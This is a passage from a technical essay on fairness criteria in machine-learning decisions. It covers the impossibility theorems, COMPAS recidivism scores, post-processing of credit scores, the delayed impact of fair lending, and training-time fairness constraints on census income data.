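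The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so (1 − p) × x + p × y = p, or

(1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y)

The balance conditions require the same x and y in both groups. If the groups have different values of p, the equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1. Everyone who reoffends then has a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

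The loan score is calibrated and shows the imbalance. Borrowers who repay average 0.76 in group A and 0.64 in group B, and those who default average 0.50 in group A and 0.29 in group B.

The exception for equal base rates guarantees only that a score giving everyone the base rate meets all three conditions. Such a score cannot distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk ones, and a more informative score that meets all three conditions may not exist. The theorem also applies however the scores are produced, so a judge who estimates probabilities by hand faces the same conflict.

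### How much room the theorems leave

Neither result rules out meeting the criteria approximately. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if their conditions hold to within a relative error ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or people who reoffend have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε), where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + ¾)

Given the 12-point difference in base rates in Broward County, the bound excludes errors below about 1.2% unless people who reoffend have an average score of at least 0.88. With an error of 5%, f(ε) is 0.32 and the bound excludes nothing.

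Chouldechova's identity also allows the error rates and PPV to be close across groups. Suppose a court keeps COMPAS's results for white defendants but flags fewer Black defendants. If it flags 47.5% of the Black defendants who reoffend, and its PPV for Black defendants is 64%, their false positive rate is 28.3%. Both error rates and the PPV are then within five percentage points of the figures for white defendants. However, the court misses more than half of the Black defendants who reoffend, whereas COMPAS missed 28%.

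Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality and may accept differences of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points. They work out which combinations of rates are possible given the two base rates and a tolerance. They find that a small tolerance allows many combinations that nearly equalise false positive rates, false negative rates and PPVs, even when base rates differ moderately. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, object that the analysis assumes classifiers that could assign any labels to the test cases, so a combination it counts as possible may not be achievable in practice.

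Jiang and Dobriban instead start from an existing score and calculate which true and false positive rates it can reach in each group. They choose the most accurate combination of rates that meets the criteria, and achieve it by mixing thresholds with some random decisions. On the COMPAS data, they aimed to keep four gaps within 0.05.

| Gap between groups | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged (demographic parity) | 0.28 | 0.05 |
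| True positive rate | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| False positive rate | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| PPV (predictive parity) | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Share of unflagged people who reoffend (not constrained) | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The PPV gap stayed slightly above the target, though within the variation between runs. Accuracy fell from 68% to 61%. Even a method with access to the test data reached only 62%, so a better adjustment of the same score would not have recovered much of the loss. The last row seems to me to show the more serious problem, which is that after the adjustment a low-risk label means something quite different in the two groups. A report on the four chosen criteria would not reveal this.

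Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that this kind of gap is always possible. They represent the difference between the groups' data as a vector and each criterion as a direction. A criterion holds if its direction is at right angles to the difference. Every criterion on a finite list can therefore hold while the groups still differ in a direction nobody has checked, even if their base rates are equal. This is a good reason to distrust a fairness certificate based on a checklist. It is a weaker objection to choosing a few criteria for stated reasons, because the violated criterion may be one that nobody has reason to care about, such as a requirement that the groups have the same average age.

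### Better predictions and separate stages

Improving one criterion need not worsen another. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. For a yes-or-no outcome they show that

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × [P(A ∣ Y = 1) − P(A ∣ Y = 0)]

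Imbalance is the gap between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the gap between the groups' outcome rates among people with the same score. Both are averages weighted toward outcomes or scores that have many people from both groups.

The loan score has a mean squared error of 0.16. Group A makes up 61% of the people who repay and 36% of those who default, so the right-hand side is about 0.039. The score is calibrated within each group, so this total comes entirely from imbalance. A more accurate score would reduce the total, and both kinds of gap could shrink with it. At the same accuracy, the bank can reduce one kind only by increasing the other. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in this sum, so some gaps can be large even when the total is small.

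On the COMPAS data, Elzayn and Goldin found that the total of the two kinds of gap fell as they gave their models more features. Standard fairness methods mostly reduced one kind of gap while increasing the other, and the total grew when these methods made the model less accurate. The conflict also depends on the outcome having only two possible values, yes or no. For a quantity such as income, Elzayn and Goldin construct an imperfect score that is both calibrated and balanced even though the groups' averages differ.

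Another way around the theorem is to require calibration of the score and equal error rates of the decisions based on it. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a result by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who give conditions under which a calibrated score can lead to decisions with equal error rates. This does not contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who impose all their conditions on the score. The paper combines this result with work by Jung and colleagues, in which people decide whether to obey the law partly in response to the decision rule. In that setting, the rule that minimises crime has equal error rates if the evidence is equally informative in each group. This condition seems hard to meet with criminal records, since police may watch some groups more closely than others.

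Regulators can run into these conflicts too. Kamishima (2026) argues in *Impossibility between Fairness Criteria in Machine Learning* that Japan's guidelines for AI providers seem to call for demographic parity without access to sensitive attributes, and that this is impossible unless predictions are random. The impossibility claim is too strong, since a rule could rely on useful features that carry no information about group. But where the useful features all carry such information, as in the loan example, a regulator who demands both parity and no access to sensitive attributes may get a rule that ignores the evidence.

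### What equal rates cost in public safety

Corbett-Davies and colleagues asked how much a court would lose by meeting a group criterion. Let p now be the probability that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and let c be the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. Detaining the defendant has an expected net benefit of p − c. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule is therefore to detain everyone whose p is at least c, whatever their group.

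Demographic parity requires the court to detain the same share of each group, for example 30%. Under this constraint, the court prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest 30% of each group. The risk cut-off for that 30% is higher in a group with more high-risk members, so the best rule sets a separate threshold for each group.

If false positive rates must be equal across groups, the best rule must use a risk threshold within each group, and the thresholds will almost always differ between groups. Suppose a court detains some low-risk members of a group while releasing the same number of higher-risk members. If it swaps them, it frees more harmless people than it newly detains, so the group's false positive rate falls. The court can then detain more high-risk people until the rate is back where it was. It now holds as many harmless people as before and more who would have committed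 a violent crime, so the original rule was not the best one.

To estimate the effect of imposing fairness criteria, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used ProPublica's records of 3,377 Black and white defendants and trained their own model to predict whether a defendant would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. Like COMPAS, the model did not use race as an input. They averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data. Every rule they compared detained 30% of defendants.

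| Constraint | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with a similar number of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The increases are measured against a rule that applies a single threshold to everyone. That rule detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

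These estimates assume that detention stays at 30% and that the only options are jail and release, and they leave out long-term effects. As Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out, a court could reduce wrongful detention in every group by raising the threshold, collecting better data, or replacing jail with community supervision. In the United States, race-specific thresholds would also probably trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test courts apply under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause.

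### Do unequal error rates show unequal treatment?

Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that error rates are poor evidence of the standard a court applies. A group's false positive rate depends on the court's threshold and on how risk is distributed within the group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, because the rate averages over everyone beyond the threshold, while only the court's treatment of people close to the threshold reveals its standard. In the following example, a court detains everyone with a risk of at least 50%.

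| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 with 60% risk, 100 with 20% | 50 with 70% risk, 150 with 30% |
| Expected to reoffend | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| Detained | 100 | 50 |
| Detained but would not reoffend | 40 | 15 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 12.5% |

The base rates, the threshold and the meaning of each score are the same for both groups, yet one false positive rate is more than twice the other. If police brought in another 100 members of group 1, each with a risk of 10%, the group's false positive rate would fall to 19%, although the court would treat none of the original defendants differently.

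Defenders of error-rate criteria are concerned with what happens to people who would not reoffend. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives a heavier penalty to everyone above the cut-off. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties is then

(heavier penalty − lighter penalty) × difference in false positive rates

If a high score meant serving twelve months and a low score meant serving none, then at the COMPAS error rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants who would not. Kleinberg and colleagues note that these people have done nothing to warrant their higher scores. Elzayn and Goldin defend balance as horizontal equity, the principle that people who are alike in the relevant respect should be treated alike. This argument assumes that a high score brings a penalty, and it changes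 if a high score brings help, such as support after release.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that a single threshold does not rule out discrimination. Suppose 20% of Black and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and a court detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. An official who wants to release every white defendant can sort Black defendants into groups with risk scores of 10%, 20% and 40%, but give every white defendant the average score of 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the court detains only Black defendants. Someone who compared the two groups' error rates would notice the problem.

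The objection therefore shows that a gap in error rates does not prove a double standard, but it does not make the gap acceptable to the people the score wrongly flags. A large gap is a reason to examine how the developer built the score and how heavy the penalty is. Fixing either may help more than using separate thresholds.

### Problems with COMPAS as a benchmark

ProPublica published its data, and researchers have used them ever since to test new fairness methods. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the data include too many reoffenders. ProPublica left out people without a new arrest if less than two years had passed since their assessment, but did not apply the same cut-off to people who had reoffended. This raised the two-year reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%.

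The mistake makes the PPVs of 63% and 59% too high. It barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

Other problems with the COMPAS data remain after the cut-off is corrected. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) lists objections by Bao and colleagues, including racial bias in the features, errors in the recorded race and the lack of any reliable record of who reoffended, since arrests are a faulty measure of crime. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) repeats the advice not to use COMPAS to demonstrate new methods, because results without the proper context could mislead the debate on criminal justice. *Beyond Incompatibility* reports COMPAS results only as a technical comparison with earlier work. The experiments by Jiang and Dobriban and by Elzayn and Goldin are best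 read the same way, as is the 9% increase in violent crime, an estimate from one county's arrest records.

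## Credit scores and correction after training

Courts that use COMPAS cannot retrain it, because its developer keeps the calculation private. Lenders are in a similar position with the credit scores they buy. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed a correction that leaves the score unchanged and alters only how a lender turns it into decisions. The paper also introduced the criteria of equal opportunity and equalized odds in the form that computer scientists now use.

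Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 as their test case. The US Federal Reserve had compiled them from the credit bureau TransUnion. The scores run from 300 to 850 and cover Asian, Black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic people. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best rates, and at that score 18% of people defaulted. Hardt and colleagues therefore imagined a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay. For this lender, a loan to someone who defaults costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid.

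### The region both groups can reach

Each cut-off on the score gives a group two rates: the share of its defaulters who get a loan (false positive rate) and the share of its repayers who do (true positive rate). The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots these rates for every cut-off, with the false positive rate along the bottom and the true positive rate up the side. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the cut-off is too high for anyone to get a loan. As the lender lowers the cut-off, the curve moves up and to the right, until it reaches the top right corner, where everyone gets one. A useless score gives a diagonal line, and a good one gives a curve that bows towards the top left, where the lender would approve every repayer and no defaulter. In the credit data, white people had a higher curve than the other groups, because the score predicted their defaults best.

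Equal opportunity requires all groups to be at the same height in the square. The lender picks a height, finds the cut-off that puts each group there, and adds up the cost. It repeats this for other heights and chooses the one with the lowest cost. If scores vary continuously, each group needs only one cut-off.

Equalized odds is harder to meet because the groups must be at the same point, and their curves may cross only in the corners. The lender can get around this by applying one cut-off to some randomly chosen members of a group and a second cut-off to the rest, which puts the group's rates on the straight line between the two points on its curve. A group can then reach any point between its curve and the diagonal. The points that every group can reach are those below all the curves, and the lender chooses the one with the lowest expected loss. A group whose own curve passes through that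 point gets a single cut-off. A group with a higher curve gets two, and the lender approves people who score between them with a fixed probability, deliberately ignoring some of the score's information about the group it predicts best.

### A linear programme with four unknowns

If the lender has only a yes-or-no prediction, it needs to choose just four approval probabilities, one for each prediction in each group. Choosing them is a linear programme, meaning that the cost and all the constraints are linear in those probabilities, and standard software solves it immediately.

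The loan example from the first section fits this form because it has only two scores. Group A has 400 high and 100 low applicants, group B has 200 high and 300 low, and these repay with probability 0.8 and 0.2. Write a_H and a_L for the probabilities of approving A's high and low applicants, and b_H and b_L for B's. The bank wants to minimise the expected number of wrong decisions:

560 − 240a_H + 60a_L − 120b_H + 180b_L

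The 560 is the number of good borrowers the bank would lose by refusing everyone. Approving A's 400 high applicants replaces 320 of those errors with 80 defaults, which saves 240, and the other terms work the same way. Equalized odds adds two constraints, and all four unknowns must lie between 0 and 1:

(320a_H + 20a_L) / 340 = (160b_H + 60b_L) / 220 (equal true positive rates)

(80a_H + 80a_L) / 160 = (40b_H + 240b_L) / 280 (equal false positive rates)

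The curves give the solution without software. A's curve runs straight from the bottom left corner to its original point (50%, 94.1%) and then straight to the top right corner. B's curve runs between the same corners through its original point (14.3%, 72.7%). A's curve is lower until the two cross at (43.6%, 82.1%), and B's is lower after that. Each percentage point of false positives adds 4.4 errors and each percentage point of true positives removes 5.6, so moving right along the lower curve reduces errors as long as true positives rise by more than 0.79 points for each point of false positives. They rise by 1.88 points before the crossing and by 0.32 after it, so the crossing has the fewest errors.

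| | No constraint | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High applicants approved, A and B | 100%, 100% | 77%, 100% | 87%, 100% |
| Low applicants approved, A and B | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 34% |
| True positive rate, A and B | 94%, 73% | 73%, 73% | 82%, 82% |
| False positive rate, A and B | 50%, 14% | 39%, 14% | 44%, 44% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 74.5% | 70.8% |

Equal opportunity and equalized odds both reduce accuracy less than demographic parity, which lowered the bank's accuracy to 68%. To meet equal opportunity with the least loss of accuracy, the bank refuses about 91 of A's high applicants at random and changes nothing for B, which is pure levelling down. Under equalized odds, B receives 103 more loans, of which 82 end in default.

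### What each criterion cost the lender

Hardt and colleagues calculated the imagined lender's profit under each criterion. Without a constraint, the lender sets a separate cut-off for each group, at the score where 82% of that group's members repay.

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs, no constraint | 100% |
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
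| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity cost the lender less than a quarter as much as demographic parity. Equalized odds cost more than twice as much as equal opportunity because it kept the lender from classifying any group better than the group it predicted worst. With a single cut-off, or with none of the constraints, Black people who would have repaid found it much harder to qualify than others who would have repaid, whereas under demographic parity they found it easier.

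Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in making lenders bear more of the loss from bad predictions. A lender that predicts badly for a small group can normally refuse most of its members. Under either of the paper's two criteria, bad predictions reduce the lender's profit, and the lender, unlike the applicants, can respond by collecting better data. Cole made the same argument about weak admission tests in 1973. Applicants still bear some of the loss, though. In the credit data, equalized odds made loans slightly harder to get for people in every group who would have repaid them.

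The profit figures illustrate the method and are not estimates of a real lender's losses. The 18% is the rate of default on any account, while the chance of default on a new loan at the same score was about 2%. Hardt and colleagues used the higher rate because it makes the difference between their two criteria clearer.

### What the method assumes

A lender can calculate the corrected cut-offs from summary statistics on score, group and outcome, without seeing the model or anyone's file. If the score is the best possible estimate of each person's chance of repaying, no other rule that meets the same criterion is more profitable. If the score is close to the best estimate, little profit is lost.

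But the lender must know each applicant's group, which US lending law may not let it use. It also needs reliable labels, because both criteria rely on the record of who repaid. A lender's own records can't show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The TransUnion data partly avoid this problem because they track all of a person's accounts.

Even with perfect records, the criteria cannot explain why a disparity exists. Hardt and colleagues showed this with two constructed cases. In the first, the best score adds or subtracts points for group membership. In the second, the best score measures only wealth, which determines repayment and differs between the groups. Many people would call the first score profiling and the second legitimate. Yet the joint distribution of score, group and outcome is the same in both cases, so any test that uses only those three must give the same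 result for both scores. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend using their criteria to find problems that need investigation, and warn against treating a pass as proof of fairness.

### Similar people, different decisions

One objection is that the corrected rule treats similar people differently. In the loan example under equalized odds, one low applicant in B may get a loan while another with an identical file does not. A high applicant has a 13% chance of refusal in A and none in B.

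These are separate complaints. The lottery among B's low applicants gives each the same 34% chance, so it treats them equally in advance, though it is hard to defend to the person who loses. The difference between A and B is more serious because applicants with the same probability of repaying have different chances of approval. Someone who thinks similar people deserve similar chances can accept the lottery but has to reject the difference between the groups. A defender of equalized odds would reply that, under the score alone, people who will repay are treated differently depending on how well it predicts for their group, and that the correction only shifts the unfairness so that the lender pays for it.

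Randomisation can also make results hard to reproduce. In Narla (2026), *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, a widely used tool for setting group cut-offs, part of the Fairlearn software package, gave different results on identical runs. This happened because it drew random numbers without a fixed seed (the starting value that makes the draws repeatable). Fixing the seed made the results reproducible, but the choice between two identical applicants is still just as arbitrary.

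A lender can limit how many people the correction affects. Jiang and Dobriban choose the mixture of cut-offs that changes the fewest of the original decisions. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe "reject-option" methods, which change decisions only in a band around the cut-off, where predictions are least certain. These methods can also require similar people within the band to receive similar treatment.

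### Does the constraint help the group it protects?

Whether the 103 extra loans benefit group B depends on what a default does to the borrower. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied this question with the same credit-score data, restricted to Black and white borrowers. In their simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points on the credit score, one who defaults loses 150, and a refused applicant's score stays the same. Someone who repays with probability p can therefore expect a change of

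75p − 150(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above ⅔. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs p to be at least 80%. People between 67% and 80% would thus gain on average from loans that the lender refuses to make. A constraint that extends lending to them helps the group. If it extends lending much further, the losses of people below 67% outweigh those gains.

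Liu and colleagues plot the group's average score change against its approval rate. This "outcome curve" starts at zero, peaks where the last person approved has p = ⅔, then falls below zero.

| Approval rate the constraint produces in the protected group | Effect on the group's average score |
|---|---|
| Lower than without the constraint | Rises, but by less than without the constraint |
| Somewhat higher | Rises by more than without the constraint |
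| So far past the peak that the extra gain is gone | Rises, but by less than without the constraint |
| At the point where the curve returns to zero | Does not change |
| Higher still | Falls |

An unconstrained lender never lowers the disadvantaged group's average score as long as it is more cautious than borrowers' own interests require, as in the 80% case. Demographic parity can lower that average if the group is small. The lender then loses less by approving too many people in the small group than by refusing good customers in the large one, so it raises the small group's approval rate nearly to the large group's. Equal opportunity is often more moderate. If the two groups' scores have the same spread and differ only in their average, and repayment rises steadily with the score, there are group sizes at which demographic parity does harm while equal opportunity helps. But neither constraint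 is always better than the other. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if the lender already approves a larger share of that group's repayers than of the other group's.

In the simulation, Black borrowers made up 18% of the population. When the lender lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered their average score, while equal opportunity raised it about as much as lending with no fairness constraint did. When the lender lost ten times as much, neither criterion lowered their average score, because such a lender approves few people in either group, so the equal rates are low.

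In the loan example, the same point changes give a high applicant an expected gain of 30 points and a low applicant an expected loss of 105. Group B's average score rises by 12 points without a constraint, and by the same amount under equal opportunity, which changes nothing for B. It falls by about 10 points under equalized odds, and by 30 if the bank reaches demographic parity by approving 200 of B's low applicants. More lending cannot help B here because the example has no applicants whose chance of repaying is between 67% and 80%.

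The 75-point gain and 150-point loss are assumptions, and the conclusions depend on them. The model covers one round of lending, assumes that a refusal does no damage, and treats the scores as accurate. Liu and colleagues show that if the scores understate how well a disadvantaged group would repay, the lender approves too few of its members, so a constraint can help the group in more cases.

They suggest the more direct approach of maximising the group's average score, subject to a cap on lost profit. The lender then raises the group's approval rate to the peak of the outcome curve, or as far towards it as the cap allows. This requires a good model of how loans affect borrowers. For cases where no such model exists, *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) offers a method that learns from recorded later outcomes, such as borrowers' savings rates.

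### When the lender gains too

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) used the same data to ask whether a fairer rule can also be better for the lender once scores have changed. They trained rules to minimise (1 − λ) × the lender's loss + λ × unfairness, then measured the loss and the unfairness on the population each rule had produced.

A loan to someone just below the break-even point costs the lender very little. If the borrower repays, the higher score makes them a profitable customer next time. If they default, the lender refuses them next time and loses nothing more. For this reason, when Valdrighi and colleagues defined unfairness as the refusal rate of the worse-off group, raising λ from a small value could improve one term without worsening the other. This held for any λ below about 0.19 when a repayment added 75 points to the score and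 a default subtracted 150. At 0.19, the cut-off for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, while the cut-off for white applicants did not move. When a repayment added 150 points, the limit was 0.27.

The gain disappeared when they defined unfairness as the gap between the groups' refusal rates. Under that definition, the lender closed part of the gap by refusing more white applicants, who made up 88% of the population, and its loss was lowest at λ = 0. The comparison also favors fairer rules, because it counts the lender's loss only after scores have changed, leaving out the first round.

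Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which repaying never raises a borrower's score and defaulting lowers it by 150. As λ rose, Black applicants became less likely to repay, but the lender's accuracy in the next round improved because borrowers who had defaulted were easier to refuse correctly. This should worry a regulator, since a lender that monitored only accuracy and refusal rates would have seen both improve.

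### Resetting the trade-off without retraining

A lender may learn how much its loans help or hurt only after it starts lending, so being able to change the constraint later is useful. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) describes FairBayes, a method that allows such changes for demographic parity. It uses the threshold formula from the first section, so a single number t controls both cut-offs. When the permitted gap changes, the lender searches for the smallest t that meets the new limit, which takes far less computation than retraining.

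However, correcting a finished model can lose more accuracy than training a new one with the constraint built in. Sakata and Fukuchi try to avoid this by preparing the model for later correction. They train its internal features so that people end up close to the decision boundary of the strictest rule, which allows no gap. Relaxing the limit slightly then recovers more accuracy. In their experiments, this gave better trade-offs than FairBayes and was competitive with methods that need retraining for every new limit.

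Other recent methods deal with different restrictions. Predictive parity does not fit the linear programme above because it compares ratios of the unknowns. Jiang and Dobriban fix a target value for the ratio, which makes the constraint linear, and repeat the calculation over a grid of targets. *CAFP* (2026) removes the need to know an applicant's group by averaging two counterfactual predictions for each person. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems controlled by outside vendors, includes a method that moves the threshold to maximise a weighted sum of fairness and accuracy.

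Narla tested the reliability of group cut-offs in eight evaluations with the Fairlearn tool, two of them on lending. Where the gap in positive predictions was above 20 percentage points, the correction reduced disparity in 9 of 14 cases. It also reduced disparity in the other five when Narla either excluded very small groups or set the cut-offs on data that the model had not been trained on. Where the gap was below 5 points, the correction increased disparity in 3 of 4 cases. A lender should therefore measure the gap before correcting it, and set the cut-offs on data not used for training.

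## Census income data and criteria inside the training objective

An institution that trains its own model can put a bias criterion into the training objective, so that the optimiser weighs it against fit from the start, whereas a lender that buys its score can only correct it afterwards. Researchers have tested most methods for doing this on one task, predicting from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The usual data set, known as Adult, comes from a 1994 Census Bureau survey and describes 48,842 people by 14 attributes, including age, sex and race. The prediction has no practical use, but the data are public and record the sensitive attributes. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) counted more than 300 fairness papers that used the data set. In these papers, predicting a high income stands in for approving a loan.

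### Why a count has no useful gradient

Most training relies on gradients. The optimiser calculates how a small change to each of the model's parameters (the numbers that define the rule) would affect the objective, then moves them all slightly in the direction that lowers the objective. This works only if small changes to the parameters change the objective.

Approval rates do not change smoothly as a decision rule is adjusted. Let t be a person's signed distance from the decision boundary, positive on the approval side. A group's approval rate is the share of its members with t ≥ 0. Suppose the person nearest the boundary is 0.01 away, and a small adjustment to the rule changes everyone's t by 0.001. Nobody crosses the boundary, so the rates stay the same. The gradient of the gap between groups' rates is then exactly zero, so it cannot be used to find which direction would narrow the gap.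 When a larger adjustment does move someone across, the rate jumps.

The error rate has the same defect, because it also counts decisions. Engineers solved that problem long ago by minimising a smooth substitute, or surrogate, such as the logistic loss, which is −ln of the probability the model gave to the true label. A method that trains on a bias criterion needs a surrogate for that criterion too.

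### Penalising what a decision reveals about group

Toshihiro Kamishima and colleagues proposed in 2012 to penalise the mutual information between decision and group:

I(D; S) = Σ P(d, s) × ln[ P(d, s) / (P(d) × P(s)) ], summed over both decisions d and all groups s

The optimiser minimises the logistic loss plus a weight times this quantity, which is zero exactly when every group has the same approval rate and grows as decisions make group membership easier to guess. In the loan example, where the bank approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B, the quantity is 0.086.

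To get a gradient, Kamishima and colleagues replaced each yes-or-no decision with the model's probability of a yes. In the loan example, these probabilities average 68% and 44%, and the penalty falls to 0.030, about a third of its value when computed from the bank's actual decisions.

Goel, Yaghini and Faltings (2018), in *Non-Discriminatory Machine Learning through Convex Fairness Criteria*, note that the penalty has a clear probabilistic meaning but is not convex, so an optimiser may stop at a solution that is not the best one. Training is also slow, because the method fits separate parameters for each group. Their convex alternative maximises a weighted sum of the logarithms of everyone's approval probabilities, subject to a cap on the extra training loss, and gives more weight to groups with more unfavourable labels. In the loan example, 56% of B and 32% of A default, so a given proportional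 increase in approval probability would count 1.75 times as much for a member of B. However, the objective does not include the gap itself, so a designer who wants a particular gap has to adjust the cap to reach it.

Adversarial training measures the same leak empirically, by training a second model, the adversary, to guess each person's group from the main model's output. The main model minimises its own loss minus λ times the adversary's loss, which pushes it towards outputs that make the group harder to guess. In the loan example, the best adversary would guess A for everyone approved and B for everyone refused, and would be right 70% of the time. Under demographic parity it could do no better than 50%. If the adversary also sees the true label, the target becomes equalized odds. However, an adversary may fail only because it is badly trained or too simple, and the designer may mistake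 this for fairness.

### A limit on covariance

*Fairness Constraints* uses a constraint instead of a penalty. Write sᵢ for person i's group, coded 0 or 1, and s̄ for its average. The optimiser minimises the usual loss subject to

−c ≤ (1/n) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄) × tᵢ ≤ c

The middle term is the covariance between group and distance from the boundary. Unlike an approval rate, it changes whenever anyone's distance changes. For a linear rule, t is a weighted sum of the features, so the constraint is linear in the parameters and the problem stays convex. The method needs each person's group during training but not when the rule makes decisions.

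On Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, tightening c brought the shares of women and men with a high predicted income closer together, until they were equal at about c = 0. Accuracy was similar to that of Kamishima's penalty. The constrained rules reached equality by moving some women into the high-income class and some men out of it. On a second data set, about which bank clients take up a term deposit, they only moved people in the favoured age groups out of the positive class, because that reduced accuracy less. A bank looking for customers would not want this levelling down. *Fairness Constraints* therefore also offers a version that forbids the optimiser to reject anyone in the favoured group whom the unconstrained rule accepted. This version was less accurate at the same level of equality.

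*Fairness Constraints* reports that the gap in approval rates fell along with c in its experiments, but c is not itself a limit on that gap. The paper does not derive a relation between the two, since that relation depends on the model and the data.

### When the surrogate holds and the disparity remains

Suppose each group has ten applicants, at the following distances from the boundary.

| | Distances | Average distance | Approved |
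|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | eight at +1, two at −4 | 0 | 80% |
| Group B | four at +3, six at −2 | 0 | 40% |

The covariance is zero, so this rule passes the strictest version of the constraint despite a gap of 40 points. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, show that this can happen because the covariance equals the difference between the groups' average distances from the boundary, multiplied by both groups' shares of the population. In an average, extreme cases can offset ordinary ones. Here, two applicants in A far below the boundary cancel out eight just above it.

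A better surrogate limits how much any one person can contribute. The sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at the boundary. Averaging σ(t) gives 0.59 for A and 0.45 for B, a gap of 14 points. The steeper function σ(10t) is close to 0 or 1 for all twenty applicants, so it gives the full 40-point gap.

Khatti and colleagues recommend hard constraints on steep functions like this one, or on a smoothed step function of their own. They say the real gap that remains is at most ε + γ, where ε is the gap measured with the surrogate and everyone's surrogate value lies within γ of their actual decision (0 or 1). This bound is slightly too low. If a rule approves everyone in A with a surrogate value of 0.9 and refuses everyone in B with a value of 0.1, then ε is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, but the real gap is 1. The correct limit is (ε + γ)/(1 − γ), which is almost the same when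 γ is small. No such bound exists for the covariance, because distances have no upper limit.

Khatti and colleagues trained models on Adult and a data set on law students, requiring the lower approval rate to be at least a fraction δ of the higher one. With the plain sigmoid, the models fell well short of the required fraction. With a sigmoid 50 times steeper, they matched it. Accuracy stayed high even where the constraint forced the model to change. Khatti and colleagues also tried penalties instead of constraints. On the law data, a heavier penalty sometimes left a larger disparity, which they attribute to the harder optimisation problem.

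The drawback of imitating a step closely is that the function has almost no gradient away from the boundary. For someone at a distance of 1 from the boundary, the slope of σ(10t) is about 400 times smaller than that of σ(t). Khatti and colleagues report no extra difficulty in training, but their main experiments used fairly small models and all the training data at every step.

### A game between a learner and a price-setter

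*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) keeps the criterion as a count without needing its gradient. It treats training as a game between two players. One chooses a rule to minimise error plus the weighted sum of violations, and the other sets the penalty weight on each constraint to maximise that total. At equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing their choice, the rule has the lowest error that the constraints allow.

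The algorithm has five steps. M is a cap on the sum of the Lagrange multipliers, η sets how fast they change, and ν is the required accuracy.

1. Give each constraint k a running total θₖ, starting at 0.
2. Convert the totals into prices: λₖ = M × exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(θⱼ)), where the sum covers all constraints.
3. Work out what approving and refusing each past case would cost at these prices, and train the rule with the lowest total cost.
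4. Average all the rules so far, and all the prices so far. Stop if neither player could gain more than ν by departing from these averages.
5. Otherwise, add η × (violation by the latest rule − violation allowed) to each θₖ and return to step 2.

The result is a randomised rule, which picks one of the trained rules at random for each applicant.

For demographic parity with two groups there are four constraints, because each group's approval rate may be neither above nor below the overall rate. Let λ_g be the price for "group g is too high" minus the price for "group g is too low", and let p_g be the group's share of the population. Refusing someone costs 1 if they would have repaid and 0 otherwise. Approving them costs

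(1 if they default, 0 if not) + λ_g / p_g − (sum of λ_g over the groups)

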